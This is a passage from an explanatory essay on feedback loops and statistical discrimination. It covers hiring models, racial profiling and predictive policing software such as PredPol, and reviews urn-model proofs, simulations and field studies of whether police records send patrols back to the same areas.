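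In other models, identical groups can become unequal more easily. In Coate and Loury's model, the two groups don't affect each other, so west-siders lose nothing if east-siders catch up. Andrea Moro and Peter Norman assumed instead that firms need both skilled and unskilled workers. When more west-siders become skilled, skill becomes less scarce and east-siders have less reason to acquire it. The groups may then specialise in different jobs, even if only one outcome would be possible under equal treatment. The better-off group then stands to lose if this changes.

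Real differences in circumstances can also produce a gap. Coate and Loury consider a group for whom qualifying costs more on average, perhaps because its schools are worse. Fewer of its members would qualify even if employers treated everyone alike. The employer would see the same 60% and 30% whether the gap came from the schools or from its own rejections, and a real gap could well come from both. The cause matters for policy. A cheaper course would help if cost were the problem, but it would not help the east-siders in the example, because nobody beyond the original 30% would pay even a small fee for a course that could not get them the job.

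### Deleting the group from the inputs

One remedy is to forbid the employer to consider which side of the city applicants come from. This works if the two sides are the same size. The employer then treats all applicants as one group, of whom 45% are qualified, so someone who passes is 65% likely to be qualified and gets the job. East-siders now have a reason to take the course, and in the next round 60% of people on both sides qualify. But if west-siders make up only a quarter of applicants, only 37.5% of all applicants are qualified, someone who passes is 57% likely to be qualified, and the employer rejects everyone. The share of west-siders who qualify then drops to 30% too, so the rule still makes the two sides equal, but by making the west worse off.

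Coate and Loury thought such a rule would rarely be enforceable for human decisions, because a regulator would have to see everything the employer saw. A regulator can more easily check that a model's inputs leave out the applicant's side of the city, but other inputs may reveal it. For example, the school each applicant attended may predict it almost perfectly, in which case the trap remains.

People who use a model's output may also take group membership into account. *Statistical Discrimination in Ratings-Guided Markets* (2020) shows that a market can discriminate even if its rating algorithm treats both groups identically, because buyers may interpret the same rating differently for each group. In university admissions, using the same pass mark for both groups can leave a stereotype intact, according to Krishnamurthy and Edlin in *Affirmative Action and Stereotypes in Higher Education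 Admissions*. If social inequality means that fewer students from one group score far above the mark, the admitted students from that group will be weaker on average. Removing the stereotype would then require a higher standard for the disadvantaged group, which few people would consider fair.

A model that ignores group membership may also be wrong about some groups, and its errors do not always disadvantage the poorer group. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited 79,251 personal loans made in 2019 through a US online platform. US law forbids lenders to use race or gender in such decisions, so the platform's model left them out, and the researchers estimated them from borrowers' names and other data. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men returned 8.3% and loans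 to women 9.1%. The platform aimed for higher returns on riskier loans, and Black borrowers and men were among the riskier groups, so their lower returns suggest that the platform charged them too little for their risk.

The platform withheld its risk score, so the researchers trained a substitute model on the same inputs. The substitute was well calibrated for white, Asian and Hispanic borrowers, but it underestimated the risk of default among Black borrowers and slightly overestimated it among women. The platform's prices were consistent with this. At any given interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men. Adding race and gender to the substitute model corrected the calibration. It would also have lowered the approval rate for Black borrowers by three percentage points, raised their average interest rate by 0.8 points, and raised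 the approval rate for women by 1.5 points.

These errors resemble those of the employer in its first round without group information. That employer estimates a 65% chance of being qualified for everyone who passes, although the true figures are 77% in the west and 49% in the east. The mistake lets the east catch up, whereas a separate, accurate figure for each side would have kept the two apart. The same may not be true of loans. Coots and colleagues did not test whether cheaper credit helped Black borrowers repay. If it did, a better-calibrated model could raise their default rate, as the surcharge did in the postcode example. Otherwise, the miscalibration only cost the lender money.

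### Preferential treatment

A regulator could instead require the employer to accept the same share of applicants from each side. Suppose east-siders are a tenth of applicants. The employer accepts 70% of west-siders, so it must also accept 70% of east-siders, but only 55% of them pass the test. The cheapest way to comply is to accept every east-sider who passes and a third of those who fail. An east-sider's chance of getting the job is then 93% with the course and 60% without it. The course raises that chance by 33 percentage points, compared with zero before the quota and 50 for a west-sider.

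The outcome depends on how much the course costs the 30% of east-siders who would take it only to get the job. If it costs less than a third of the job's value, they take it. The qualified share of east-siders then rises to 60%, the employer no longer needs to accept anyone who failed, and the regulator can lift the quota without losing the gains. If the course costs between a third and a half of the job's value, they don't take it, although west-siders facing the same cost do. The east's qualified share stays at 30%, the employer's low opinion stays accurate, and lifting the quota would put east-siders out of the skilled jobs again.

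Coate and Loury call the second outcome a patronising equilibrium. They proved that it can arise in a range of conditions if the disadvantaged group is small enough, and that a quota can leave fewer of that group's members qualified than before. They also showed that a quota must end the trap if a stricter standard always reduces the share of a group that gets the job, even after people adjust their decisions about whether to qualify. This is roughly the case if the test reveals little about who is qualified, or if the average worker would find qualifying a poor investment even under the most favourable standard.

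Coate and Loury generally preferred paying disadvantaged workers a bonus for getting the better job, because this raises the reward for qualifying even if employers lower their standards. But a bonus has no effect if people have no chance of getting the job. For a group that employers never hire for it, they thought a quota might be the only way to make progress.

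## How can crime records send police back to the same streets?

In Coate and Loury's model, east-siders fell behind because the employer's low opinion of them changed their behaviour. Two groups can come to look different in crime records even if nobody changes their behaviour, because police find crime mainly where they look for it.

In *Against Prediction* (2008), the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt called one version of this the ratchet effect, a growing gap between a group's share of offenders and its share of the people the police catch. Diggit Magazine's *The irrationality of ethnic profiling* recounts his example of a city of a million people, 200,000 of whom belong to a minority. In the minority 8% offend, compared with 6% in the majority, so a quarter of all offenders belong to the minority. If the police search 10,000 people at random, they catch 640 offenders, a quarter of them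 from the minority. If they make 4,000 of those searches among the minority instead, they catch 680 offenders, 47% of them from the minority.

The ratchet starts if the police use that 47% to decide where to search next. If they give the minority 47% of the following year's searches, its share of those caught rises to 54%. The year after that it is 61%, and after eight years it is about 90%. The ratio of minority to majority arrests grows each year by a factor of 8/6, the ratio of the two offending rates. Yet the minority still accounts for a quarter of offenders. Arrests per search stay at 8% for the minority and 6% for the majority, so police who divided arrests by searches would see how small the real difference was.

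*Looking at Prediction from an Economics Perspective* (2018), a reply to *Against Prediction*, argues that statistical prediction has no theoretical flaw if the authorities implement it properly, and that the ratchet argument rests on questionable assumptions. In the example above, the ratchet effect occurs only because the police shift their searches gradually. If the offending rates never changed, police trying to maximise successful searches would search only the minority from the first day.

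The example also leaves out deterrence, which would limit the ratchet but not undo it. Economists who defend profiling expect extra searches to reduce offending in the minority until searches of both groups succeed equally often. The minority's share of arrests then stops growing, but it doesn't fall back, because a group that receives 60% of the searches makes up 60% of those caught, whatever its share of offenders. Measuring the distortion requires knowing how often each group offends when the police search at random, which Harcourt calls the natural offending rate. He conceded that the data on American highway searches did not contain this rate, and offered only "reasonable conjectures" about the size of the effect.

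Harcourt also argued that profiling can increase crime overall. Suppose profiling lowers the minority's offending rate from 8% to 7%, but the majority's rate rises from 6% to 6.5% because the police now search them less. The minority then has 2,000 fewer offenders, while the majority has 4,000 more. In *Harcourt contra divinationem*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi accepts that the proof holds within the model but points out that nobody knows how strongly crime responds to policing.

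### PredPol and Oakland's drug crimes

In Harcourt's example, somebody has to decide to use last year's arrests to guide this year's searches. Predictive policing software makes that step automatic. PredPol, one of the largest American vendors, used an algorithm that its developers adapted from earthquake forecasting and described in an academic journal. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) reports tests of the method with police in Los Angeles and Kent.

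The algorithm treats crimes like earthquakes, which make further shocks nearby more likely for a while. For each small area of a city it calculates

predicted rate at time t = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the area's background rate, and the sum runs over the times tᵢ of all earlier incidents in the area. An incident immediately raises the predicted rate by θω, and the increase fades at a speed set by ω. In the model, each incident triggers an average of θ more. If θ were 0.2 and ω were 0.1 per day, a burglary would initially add 0.02 incidents a day to the forecast, and half of that increase would be gone after about a week. The areas with the highest predicted rates receive extra patrols the next day.

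PredPol's algorithm made its forecasts from crimes in police records. Its developers stressed that it used only the type, place and time of those crimes, and no personal information. An extra recorded incident raised the forecast by the same amount whether more crime had taken place or an officer had happened to be there to see it.

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, examined what the algorithm would have done with drug crimes in Oakland, California. They chose drugs because a national health survey estimates drug use independently of the police. They combined the survey with a synthetic population, a simulated list of residents that matches the census, to estimate how many drug users lived in each part of the city. Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but two largely non-white, low-income areas, around West Oakland and International Boulevard, had about 200 times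 as many drug arrests as places outside them.

Lum and Isaac then ran the algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It mostly flagged areas that were already overrepresented in the records. If police had followed its predictions, they would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

This result shows inherited bias but no feedback loop, since the simulated patrols had not yet added anything to the records. To create a loop, Lum and Isaac increased the number of crimes observed by 20% wherever the algorithm sent police, and fed the extra crimes back into it. The gap between its predictions for targeted and untargeted areas then grew wider than it had been with the original records alone. They conclude that such software is "predicting future policing, not future crime". Because they assumed the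 20% increase, the simulation shows what would follow if officers found more crime in the places they target, but not whether officers actually do.

Lum answered other objections in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. Some critics said that PredPol used crime reports, not arrests. Lum replied that the Oakland data were also crime reports, including incidents that led to no arrest. Critics also argued that people do not always take drugs at home, so a map of where users live may be a poor map of drug crime. She replied that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession rather than dealing. The loop would appear even if the map were wrong, because it depends only on the extra recorded crimes.

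PredPol also did not forecast drug crime, and The Markup (2021) notes that the study did not use any of the company's predictions. Lum defends the study by saying that its argument applies to any model that treats police records as a fair sample of crime. That is true of the general mechanism, but its strength depends on the type of crime. Drug possession usually has no victim to report it, so records of it depend much more on where officers go than records of burglary do, since a burglary victim may well call the police.

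### An urn filled with past incidents

A crime can enter police records as a discovered incident, which officers recorded because they were present, or as a reported incident, which someone told them about. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) set out to prove what happens when a model learns only from discovered incidents.

In a simplified model, a precinct has one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn contains a red ball for each past incident in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every morning the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back, and goes to the area it stands for. If the officer discovers a crime there, a new ball of the same colour goes into the urn. The more incidents an area has on record, the more often the officer visits it. The officer finds crime in each area at its true rate.

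Suppose first that crime is equally common in both areas. If A has 60 of the 100 balls, it receives 60% of the visits on average and therefore 60% of the new balls, so its share has no tendency to move towards the correct 50%, though it can still change by chance. Mathematicians call this a Pólya urn and have proved that the share always settles at a value drawn from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls of each colour. If the urn starts with 60 red and 40 black balls, A's long-run share of patrols will usually lie between 50% and 70%. If it starts with one ball of each colour, every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely.

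In Hardt's recursion, A's share of the record has a stable signal of 0 and a feedback strength of 1, so any share reproduces itself and retraining on more data doesn't help. An officer who instead chose an area each day by tossing a fair coin would eventually learn that the areas were the same.

Now suppose that a visit to A uncovers a crime with probability λ_A, and a visit to B with probability λ_B. If n_A and n_B are the current numbers of balls, the chance that the next new ball is for A is

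n_Aλ_A / (n_Aλ_A + n_Bλ_B)

For A's share of the urn, x, to remain steady, new balls must arrive in the same proportion as the old ones:

x = xλ_A / (xλ_A + (1 − x)λ_B)

This simplifies to x(1 − x)(λ_A − λ_B) = 0. If the crime rates differ, the only solutions are x = 0 and x = 1, where one area gets every patrol. With rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, an evenly filled urn gains 11 balls for B for every 10 for A, so B's share rises, as it does from any other mixture. Ensign and colleagues prove that all patrols end up in B, whatever the starting numbers, as long as each area has at least one ball. Allocating patrols in proportion to crime would have sent about 52% of them to B.

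The proof shows where patrols end up but not how long they take to get there. With rates this close, the shift is very slow. In the urn's average path, the ratio of B's balls to A's is proportional to the number of A's balls raised to the power 0.1. If both areas start with 100 incidents, B reaches two-thirds of the patrols only once A's record has grown about a thousandfold (2¹⁰ = 1,024). At one patrol a day, that would take thousands of years.

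The proportions in the urn change more slowly when the record is long, because each new incident alters them less. They would change faster in software that uses only recent data. If the police set each year's patrols entirely by the previous year's discoveries, as in the profiling example, the ratio would grow by a tenth every year, and B would have two-thirds of the patrols within eight years.

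The result also counts as a failure only by the standard Ensign and colleagues assume, which is that each area's share of the police should match its share of the crime. If patrols had no effect on crime, an officer who only wanted to discover as many crimes as possible would do best to visit B every day. But the police would then collect no more information about A, so they could not tell from their own discoveries if it became the worse area.

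For a more realistic test, Ensign and colleagues filled the urn with Lum and Isaac's Oakland data. The area with the most recorded drug crime started with 609 balls and the next one with 379. Based on the health survey, the first area had an estimated 3.69 incidents of drug use a day and the second had 2.82, so the first should have received 56.7% of the patrols. Each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing every day, to imitate software that uses only recent records. Over 1,000 simulated days, the share of patrols sent to the first area moved towards 100%.

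The researchers repeated the exercise, replacing the second-busiest area with a randomly chosen one. Police had recorded only 7 incidents there, compared with 609 in the busiest area, but it had an estimated 2.36 incidents a day, almost two-thirds of the busiest area's rate. The busiest area's correct share was 61.0%, but its share in the urn again moved towards 100%.

Ensign and colleagues also simulated PredPol's own algorithm 300 times, each over a year, training it each day on the previous 180 days of records. Its predictions fluctuated wildly from one run to the next, neither settling at the correct rates nor moving steadily to 100% for one area. The simulation supports the claim that the algorithm can mislead the police when it learns from their discoveries, but one area steadily took over only in the urn model.

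### What reported incidents change

Real police records also include crimes that residents report, which can come from areas no officer visited. Ensign and colleagues therefore give discovered incidents a weight w_d and reported ones a weight w_r, where the weights add up to 1. They assume that residents report crimes in proportion to the true crime rate.

With equal weights, the Oakland urn still sends too many patrols to the busiest area, but the error is far smaller. The following arithmetic does not appear in the paper, but it applies the paper's model to the two busiest areas. Let x be the busiest area's share of patrols. Both areas produce reported incidents every day, while each produces discovered incidents only on the days the officer visits. The average daily additions to the urn are

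busiest area: 0.5 × 3.69 × (1 + x)

second area: 0.5 × 2.82 × (2 − x)

The share is steady when the busiest area's part of these additions equals x:

x = 3.69(1 + x) / [3.69(1 + x) + 2.82(2 − x)]

Multiplying out gives

0.87x² + 5.64x − 3.69 = 0

and the solution between 0 and 1 is x ≈ 0.599. The busiest area therefore gets about 60% of the patrols, roughly three percentage points too many, compared with 43 points too many when the urn contains only discovered incidents. The same calculation with other weights gives the following long-run shares for the busiest area.

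| Weight on discovered incidents | Compared with the second-busiest area | Compared with the random area |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56.7% | 61.0% |
| 50% | 59.9% | 65.9% |
| 90% | 77.6% | 85.5% |
| 99% | 96.9% | 98.3% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Most of the distortion in this model thus comes from relying on discovered incidents alone, or almost alone. Ensign and colleagues correctly emphasise that reported incidents cannot remove the error entirely, but the error is modest until discoveries dominate the record. Weighting reported and discovered incidents equally still favours reports, which then supply about two-thirds of the new record because they come in from both areas every day, while discoveries come from only one.

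Reported incidents also keep the starting records from affecting the long-run result. If crime is equally common in both areas and the weights are equal, A's share of the new record is 1/3 + x/3. This is Hardt's recursion with a stable signal of 1/3 and a feedback strength of 1/3, so A's share settles at one half from any starting point.

This reassurance depends on how accurately the reports reflect crime. Lum and Isaac point out that people's willingness to call the police varies with how much they trust them and how much policing they want. Suppose two areas have the same amount of crime, but residents of one report it half as often. In the urn model, two-thirds of patrols eventually go to the area with more reports, even though officers discover crime at the same rate in both. Patrols may also influence reporting, since people can report crime to an officer they see on the street. Some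 of the supposedly independent reports would then be part of the feedback loop.

### Correcting for where officers went

Police usually know where they sent their officers, and Ensign and colleagues use this information to correct crime records. Suppose officers spend 90 days in area A and 10 in area B, and discover one crime each day. The record shows 90 crimes in A and 10 in B, although both areas have the same crime rate. The correction keeps each discovered incident with a probability equal to the other area's share of patrols, which is 10% for incidents in A and 90% for incidents in B. About 9 incidents from each area remain in the record.

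In the urn, the chance of adding a ball on a given day becomes

for A: x × λ_A × (1 − x)

for B: (1 − x) × λ_B × x

Dividing one expression by the other cancels the x(1 − x) they share, so new balls arrive in the ratio λ_A to λ_B however patrols are currently distributed. The urn therefore converges on the true proportions.

Dropping incidents wastes data, removing 82 of the 100 in the example. The alternative is to keep every incident and divide it by the probability that an officer was there to discover it. The 90 incidents in A become 90/0.9 = 100, and the 10 in B become 10/0.1 = 100. Survey statisticians have done this since 1952, when Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the method for samples in which some people are more likely to appear than others. If a pollster interviews one in 100 city residents but one in 10 villagers, each city resident's answer must count ten times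 as much as a villager's.

Both methods fail if the police never visit an area, because there are no discovered incidents to keep or weight. If visits are rare, the estimates become erratic, because a single crime discovered in an area that officers visit on 1% of days would count as 100. The correction therefore works best if the police keep some patrols in every area, whatever the model recommends.

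It must also leave reported incidents unfiltered, since they come in regardless of where the officer went. When a record mixes reports with discoveries, Ensign and colleagues filter only the discoveries. They also count reports at full weight in the area the officer did not visit, to make up for the discoveries missing there. This would require the police to label each incident as discovered or reported.

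In the simulations, the corrected urns converged on about 56.7% and 61.0%. Once the researchers filtered PredPol's input, its predictions also fluctuated around the correct shares, though they remained noisy. The filter does not change the algorithm, so a police force could apply it to software whose workings the vendor keeps secret.

### Where the urn differs from a city

Ensign and colleagues model two areas and one kind of record, a simple count. They expect the same problem with more areas, but note that patterns of discovery and reporting may differ between crimes, and that software may use other information, such as demographics.

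The correction adjusts for how often officers visit an area but not for how hard they look once there. If they find 20% more crime per visit in A, as Lum and Isaac assumed for targeted places, the corrected record will show 20% more crime in A even if the areas are identical. A would then receive about 55% of the patrols. This error is much smaller than sending every patrol to A, but reweighting by visits cannot remove it. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might fail if discovered and reported incidents do not track true crime, and that there is considerable evidence of uneven reporting.

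The urn model also keeps crime rates fixed, so patrols deter nobody and the feedback works only through which crimes get recorded. If patrols do deter crime, one area won't necessarily end up with all of them. Suppose a visit to B has an 11% chance of uncovering a crime if police almost never go there, falling steadily to 9% if they go every day, and that the figures for A are 10% and 8%. The urn then settles with three-quarters of the patrols in B. At that split, a visit to either area has a 9.5% chance of uncovering a crime. The two areas then have equal crime rates, but police discover three times as many crimes in B.

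## Does the policing loop appear in real cities?

The urn model and the Oakland simulation both assume that officers go where the software sends them and that their presence adds crimes to the record. But in a given city, officers might ignore the software, or their patrols might prevent more crimes than they uncover.

### Simulations built on city data

In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) simulated policing in Baltimore, where police began using predictive tools around 2018. They used the city's real crime records but had to make assumptions about how police respond to them. They compared PredPol's published algorithm with hot-spot policing, the older practice of sending officers where recent crimes are most concentrated. Their hot-spot method draws a smooth density map of past crimes from either the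 last month or the last year of records.

Every simulated day, each method placed officers in neighbourhoods. One officer had a 50% chance of detecting each crime in the neighbourhood, two had a 75% chance, and so on. Detected crimes went into the next day's data. Half of the settings also included a random 40% of all crimes, to represent those residents report. The researchers also varied the number of officers (40 or 400) and the type of crime (all crimes or only aggravated assaults). This gave eight settings, each covering 300 days.

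Averaged over the whole period, PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. In six, it also came closest to giving Black and White neighbourhoods the same amount of policing relative to their crime. But its patrols became less evenly spread across neighbourhoods in all eight settings, compared with six for the one-month map and three for the one-year map. By the last day, the one-year map was detecting the most crime in six settings. A police force that judged the methods on a short trial could therefore choose one that does worse later.

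Semsar and colleagues' measure of accuracy favours methods that spread officers out. A second officer in a neighbourhood raises the chance of detecting a crime there by 25 percentage points, but a third raises it by only 12.5, so any method that concentrates officers will miss more crimes elsewhere.

The direction of the racial skew depended on which crimes PredPol's algorithm was trained on. Patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods when the training data covered only aggravated assaults. With data on all crimes, they shifted in most settings towards White neighbourhoods, and places such as Mount Vernon and Canton ended up with a larger share of the police than of the crime. In some runs the racial gap narrowed, but only because police were moving away from the group that had more of them at the start. A longer run might have reopened the gap in the other direction.

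"Crime" here means recorded crime. Semsar and colleagues treated Baltimore's police records as complete, so if those records already exaggerated crime in Black neighbourhoods, the extra patrols there would look justified in the simulation. They also gave every neighbourhood the same reporting rate and assumed that patrols do not deter crime. Patrols added to the data in all eight settings, so there is no run without feedback for comparison. Some of the drift may also reflect real changes in where crime took place.

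Crime reporting rates vary between neighbourhoods. In a survey by Bogotá's chamber of commerce for the first half of 2014, between 13% and 33% of crime victims had gone to the police, depending on the district. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, used these figures to simulate six years of crime in the city. They trained an algorithm similar to PredPol's only on the reported crimes, and each day had it choose the 50 one-kilometre squares with the most predicted crime.

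The district of Usaquén had the highest share of victims in the survey and the lowest reporting rate, and the algorithm placed only a fifth as many hot spots there as it should have. In Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported the crime, it placed 26% too many. A square in the low-reporting district of Rafael Uribe Uribe had to have 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy for the algorithm to select it.

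Akpinar and colleagues did not simulate patrols, so their result is not a feedback loop. The error would still return at every retraining, because victims in some districts would keep reporting a smaller share of crimes. Dividing each prediction by the district's reporting rate gave many districts roughly the right number of hot spots, but often in the wrong squares, because a district-wide rate does not show where the unreported crimes took place.

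One US study that Akpinar and colleagues review found that victims reported 44% of assaults in which both parties were Black, compared with 25% to 33% for other racial pairings. If that pattern holds more widely, software trained on victims' reports could overstate crime in Black neighbourhoods relative to others, even if patrols did not affect the data.

### Is the data or the algorithm at fault?

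In *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*, Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022) started with unbiased data. They scattered simulated crimes at random over a grid of 1,600 squares, so that no square was more prone to crime than another. The police learned of about 30% of crimes everywhere, and of a larger share wherever PredPol's algorithm predicted more crime. The loop was visible by day 10, and by day 48 the grid had split into squares with many recorded crimes and squares with few.

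The split did not appear when patrols raised the recording rate only slightly above a higher starting level. A further run, meant to resemble the English county of Kent, was inconclusive because it had too few crimes per square. (The crime profile came from Hackney, which the paper places in Kent, although it is a London borough.)

Chapman and colleagues conclude that the choice of model can create a biased loop even without biased data. In their Bogotá study, Akpinar and colleagues blame the data, and found much the same skew when they replaced the PredPol-style algorithm with a simple moving average of past crimes. The two studies examine different faults, although Semsar and colleagues present their findings as rival explanations. The Bogotá data are misleading before any algorithm uses them, whereas the data on Chapman's grid start out fair and become misleading because patrols follow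 the algorithm's predictions.

Chapman and colleagues also ran a small test in which patrols had no effect on whether crimes were recorded. The algorithm correctly treated the random crimes as background, and no hot spots formed. The algorithm was the same as before, so it cannot have caused the split by itself. The Baltimore comparison suggests that the algorithm can still affect how quickly a loop builds.

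### The Los Angeles trial

Field trials observe real officers instead of assuming how police behave. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed arrests from a trial that ran in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, a random draw decided whether a division's officers received a map made by the algorithm or by the division's own crime analyst. Each map marked 20 squares, 500 feet on each side, for officers to patrol when they had time. The officers did not know which kind of map they had.

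The table compares the two kinds of day, after an adjustment in North Hollywood for its smaller number of algorithm days.

| Division | Map | Arrests in the whole division | Arrests in marked squares | Arrests per 100 recorded crimes in marked squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | Analyst | 1,016 | 33 | 14.9 |
| Foothill | Algorithm | 1,092 | 61 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | Analyst | 1,614 | 34 | 7.0 |
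| North Hollywood | Algorithm | 1,531 | 57 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | Analyst | 2,840 | 102 | 10.3 |
| Southwest | Algorithm | 2,702 | 208 | 10.7 |

The algorithm did not significantly change the proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested, either in whole divisions or in the marked squares. It also did not significantly change any division's total arrests, but arrests in the marked squares roughly doubled. Brantingham and colleagues think this is because the algorithm was better at choosing high-crime squares, and they point out that arrests per recorded crime stayed the same or fell.

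That ratio is weaker evidence than it seems, because patrols may increase both arrests and recorded crimes in a square, which can leave the ratio unchanged. The comparison between racial groups also rests on small numbers. In Southwest's marked squares, police arrested 71 Black people on analyst days and 158 on algorithm days, but six white people on each type of day.

Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that equal proportions do not show that the arrests were fair. The analysts and the algorithm could both have sent officers to places that the police already watched too closely.

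The trial also could not reveal a loop that builds over months of retraining. If officers following the algorithm's map on Monday record a car theft they would otherwise have missed, the theft goes into the department's database, and both the algorithm and the analyst can use it on Tuesday. Any distortion that accumulates this way affects both maps, so comparing the two kinds of day largely cancels it out. A test of the loop would have to assign each district to a single method for a year or more and train each district's model only on that district's records.

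The algorithm in Los Angeles learned from reports of burglary, car theft and burglary from vehicles, not from arrests, so the extra arrests in the marked squares did not feed directly into its next predictions. Brantingham and colleagues, two of whom helped develop PredPol's method, write that "pessimism may be warranted" about software that uses arrests or crimes that police record at their own discretion.

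### Do patrols prevent crime or add to it?

If patrols deter crime, the predictions that direct them are self-defeating. In the Los Angeles trial, an average amount of patrolling reduced recorded crime by 7.4% on days when the algorithm directed patrols and by 3.5% on days when analysts did, although the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better. Akpinar and colleagues summarise two other trials. In Pittsburgh, serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in chronic ones, and 20,000 hot-spot patrols led to only four arrests. The other trial, in Shreveport, Louisiana, produced no statistical evidence of a reduction in crime.

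Pittsburgh's four arrests matter for the recording loop because patrols that deter crime without making arrests add almost nothing to arrest records. The reverse may have happened in Baltimore in 2015, when police pulled back for about a month after protests over the death of Freddie Gray, who had suffered fatal injuries in their custody. Arrests dropped while homicides and shootings rose, according to Semsar and colleagues. Looters had also taken large amounts of narcotics from about 30 pharmacies and clinics, so the pullback may not have been the only cause of the increase. But a model trained on arrests would have estimated that crime was falling.

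The most detailed evidence on PredPol in everyday use comes from an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people. Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, used a change in the software's settings. Until November 2019, the algorithm chose its squares using assaults, robberies, vehicle thefts, burglaries from cars and calls about gunfire. The police then added home and commercial burglaries, which changed the squares on officers' maps. PredPol kept calculating the old squares without sending them to anyone. Jabri could therefore compare squares officers received with similar squares the algorithm had chosen but officers never saw, after adjusting for each square's crime history.

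Sending a square to officers reduced serious property and violent crime by about three incidents per 1,000 squares per shift, from an average of 9.3. Crime also fell when Jabri included the eight surrounding squares, so it had not simply moved to them. But calls about gunfire rose by about 0.5 per 1,000, roughly equal to their average. Jabri suggests that officers heard shots and called them in, or that residents were more willing to report them when police were nearby. Jabri also found weaker evidence that recorded traffic incidents increased.

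PredPol's algorithm in this jurisdiction learned from both serious crimes and gunfire calls. The patrols reduced serious crime by more than five times as much as they increased gunfire calls, so they probably lowered the next predictions overall. If the software had learned mainly from gunfire calls or traffic stops, the patrols would have raised the counts in its data, and it might have sent officers back to the same places. As Jabri concludes, the direction of the feedback depends on which crimes the software counts.

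A self-defeating loop can mislead the police too. Suppose an area would have 12 burglaries a month without patrols, and patrols prevent one burglary for every four the software predicts. In Hardt's recursion, s is 12 and b is −0.25, so the prediction settles at 12/1.25 = 9.6, and 9.6 burglaries a month take place. The prediction is accurate, but if a police chief mistook it for the level without patrols and withdrew them, burglaries would soon rise back to 12 a month.

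Jabri also found that the benefits and harms of the patrols differed by race. In and around the squares, arrests for serious violence fell among white people but not among Black people. Arrests in traffic incidents, where officers have more discretion, shifted disproportionately towards Black people. The jurisdiction kept no data on where patrol cars went, so these are the effects of putting a square on the map, whether or not an officer visited it.

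Contact with the police may also increase later offending. A 2019 study by Juan Del Toro and colleagues followed Black and Latino adolescent boys. According to The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), the more often police stopped the boys, the more likely they were to report delinquent behaviour six, 12 and 18 months later, and emotional distress after the stops seems to have been part of the reason.

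The study by Del Toro and colleagues is the best evidence here for a behaviour loop in policing, but it covers only part of one. The researchers observed stops and did not assign them at random, so other circumstances in the boys' lives could have contributed to both the stops and the later behaviour. The stops also may not have involved a predictive model. To complete a loop, the additional offences would have to enter the records that such a model uses and then lead to more stops of the same boys or their neighbours.

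Policing can deter crime and also increase offending among adolescents, because the two effects work on different timescales and depend on what officers do. A patrol car parked on a corner may prevent a burglary that afternoon, while repeatedly stopping teenagers there may lead to more offences the following year. A trial that compares one day with the next would detect only the first effect. Heavy-handed policing may also make residents less willing to contact the authorities. The Markup cites a study in which more use of force in New York neighbourhoods led to fewer calls to 311, the city's line for non-emergency services. If calls about crime fell in the same way, recorded crime would fall even if actual crime had not.

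### What police do with the predictions

In a 2021 investigation, The Markup analysed more than 5.9 million PredPol predictions for 38 American cities and counties. The areas with the most predictions generally had larger shares of Black, Latino and low-income residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. In 20 of the 38 jurisdictions, most white residents lived in areas that the software targeted less than the median or not at all, while most Black residents lived in such areas in only four.

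That pattern does not show whether the predictions were wrong or whether they changed anything. In the eleven departments that supplied usable arrest data, arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same whether or not PredPol had predicted a crime there that day. This counts against a strong immediate effect on arrests, but it does not rule out a gradual one, because officers might keep visiting a frequently flagged area on days when it was not on the list.

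Plainfield, New Jersey, was the only one of the 38 to provide enough data on patrols to check the predictions themselves. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) compared 23,631 predictions from 2018 with crimes police later recorded, leaving out places officers had visited. Only 0.6% of the robbery or aggravated assault predictions and 0.1% of the burglary predictions were correct.

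These rates are low partly because the software made so many predictions. It made 10,141 for burglary in a period with 116 burglaries, so even if each burglary had matched one prediction, only about 1% of the predictions would have been correct. The share of crimes that the software predicted is more informative. It predicted eight of the 116 burglaries and 20 of the 139 robberies and aggravated assaults.

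The Markup also checked for a feedback loop by repeating the calculation with the visited places included, and the results barely changed. But Plainfield officers had visited only 129 of the 23,760 predicted locations, and city officials said even those visits were coincidences. A loop was very unlikely there because the police did not act on the predictions. The Markup asked the other 37 departments whether any arrest had resulted directly from a prediction, and none could name one.

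Findings about PredPol may not apply to the software its former customers use now. PredPol, which had renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, was due to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, the company behind the gunshot-detection system ShotSpotter, hired PredPol's engineers and began moving PredPol's customers to its own patrol software. SoundThinking said it had not bought the code that made the crime predictions. It had already acquired another predictive policing product, HunchLab, in 2018.

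Systems also differ in their inputs. According to Akpinar and colleagues, HunchLab's creators said that it, like PredPol, relied on victims' reports of property and violent crime rather than arrests. The Shreveport model's inputs included counts of recent juvenile arrests and of residents on probation or parole in each square, so more arrests of young people would have changed the data it used to predict crime.

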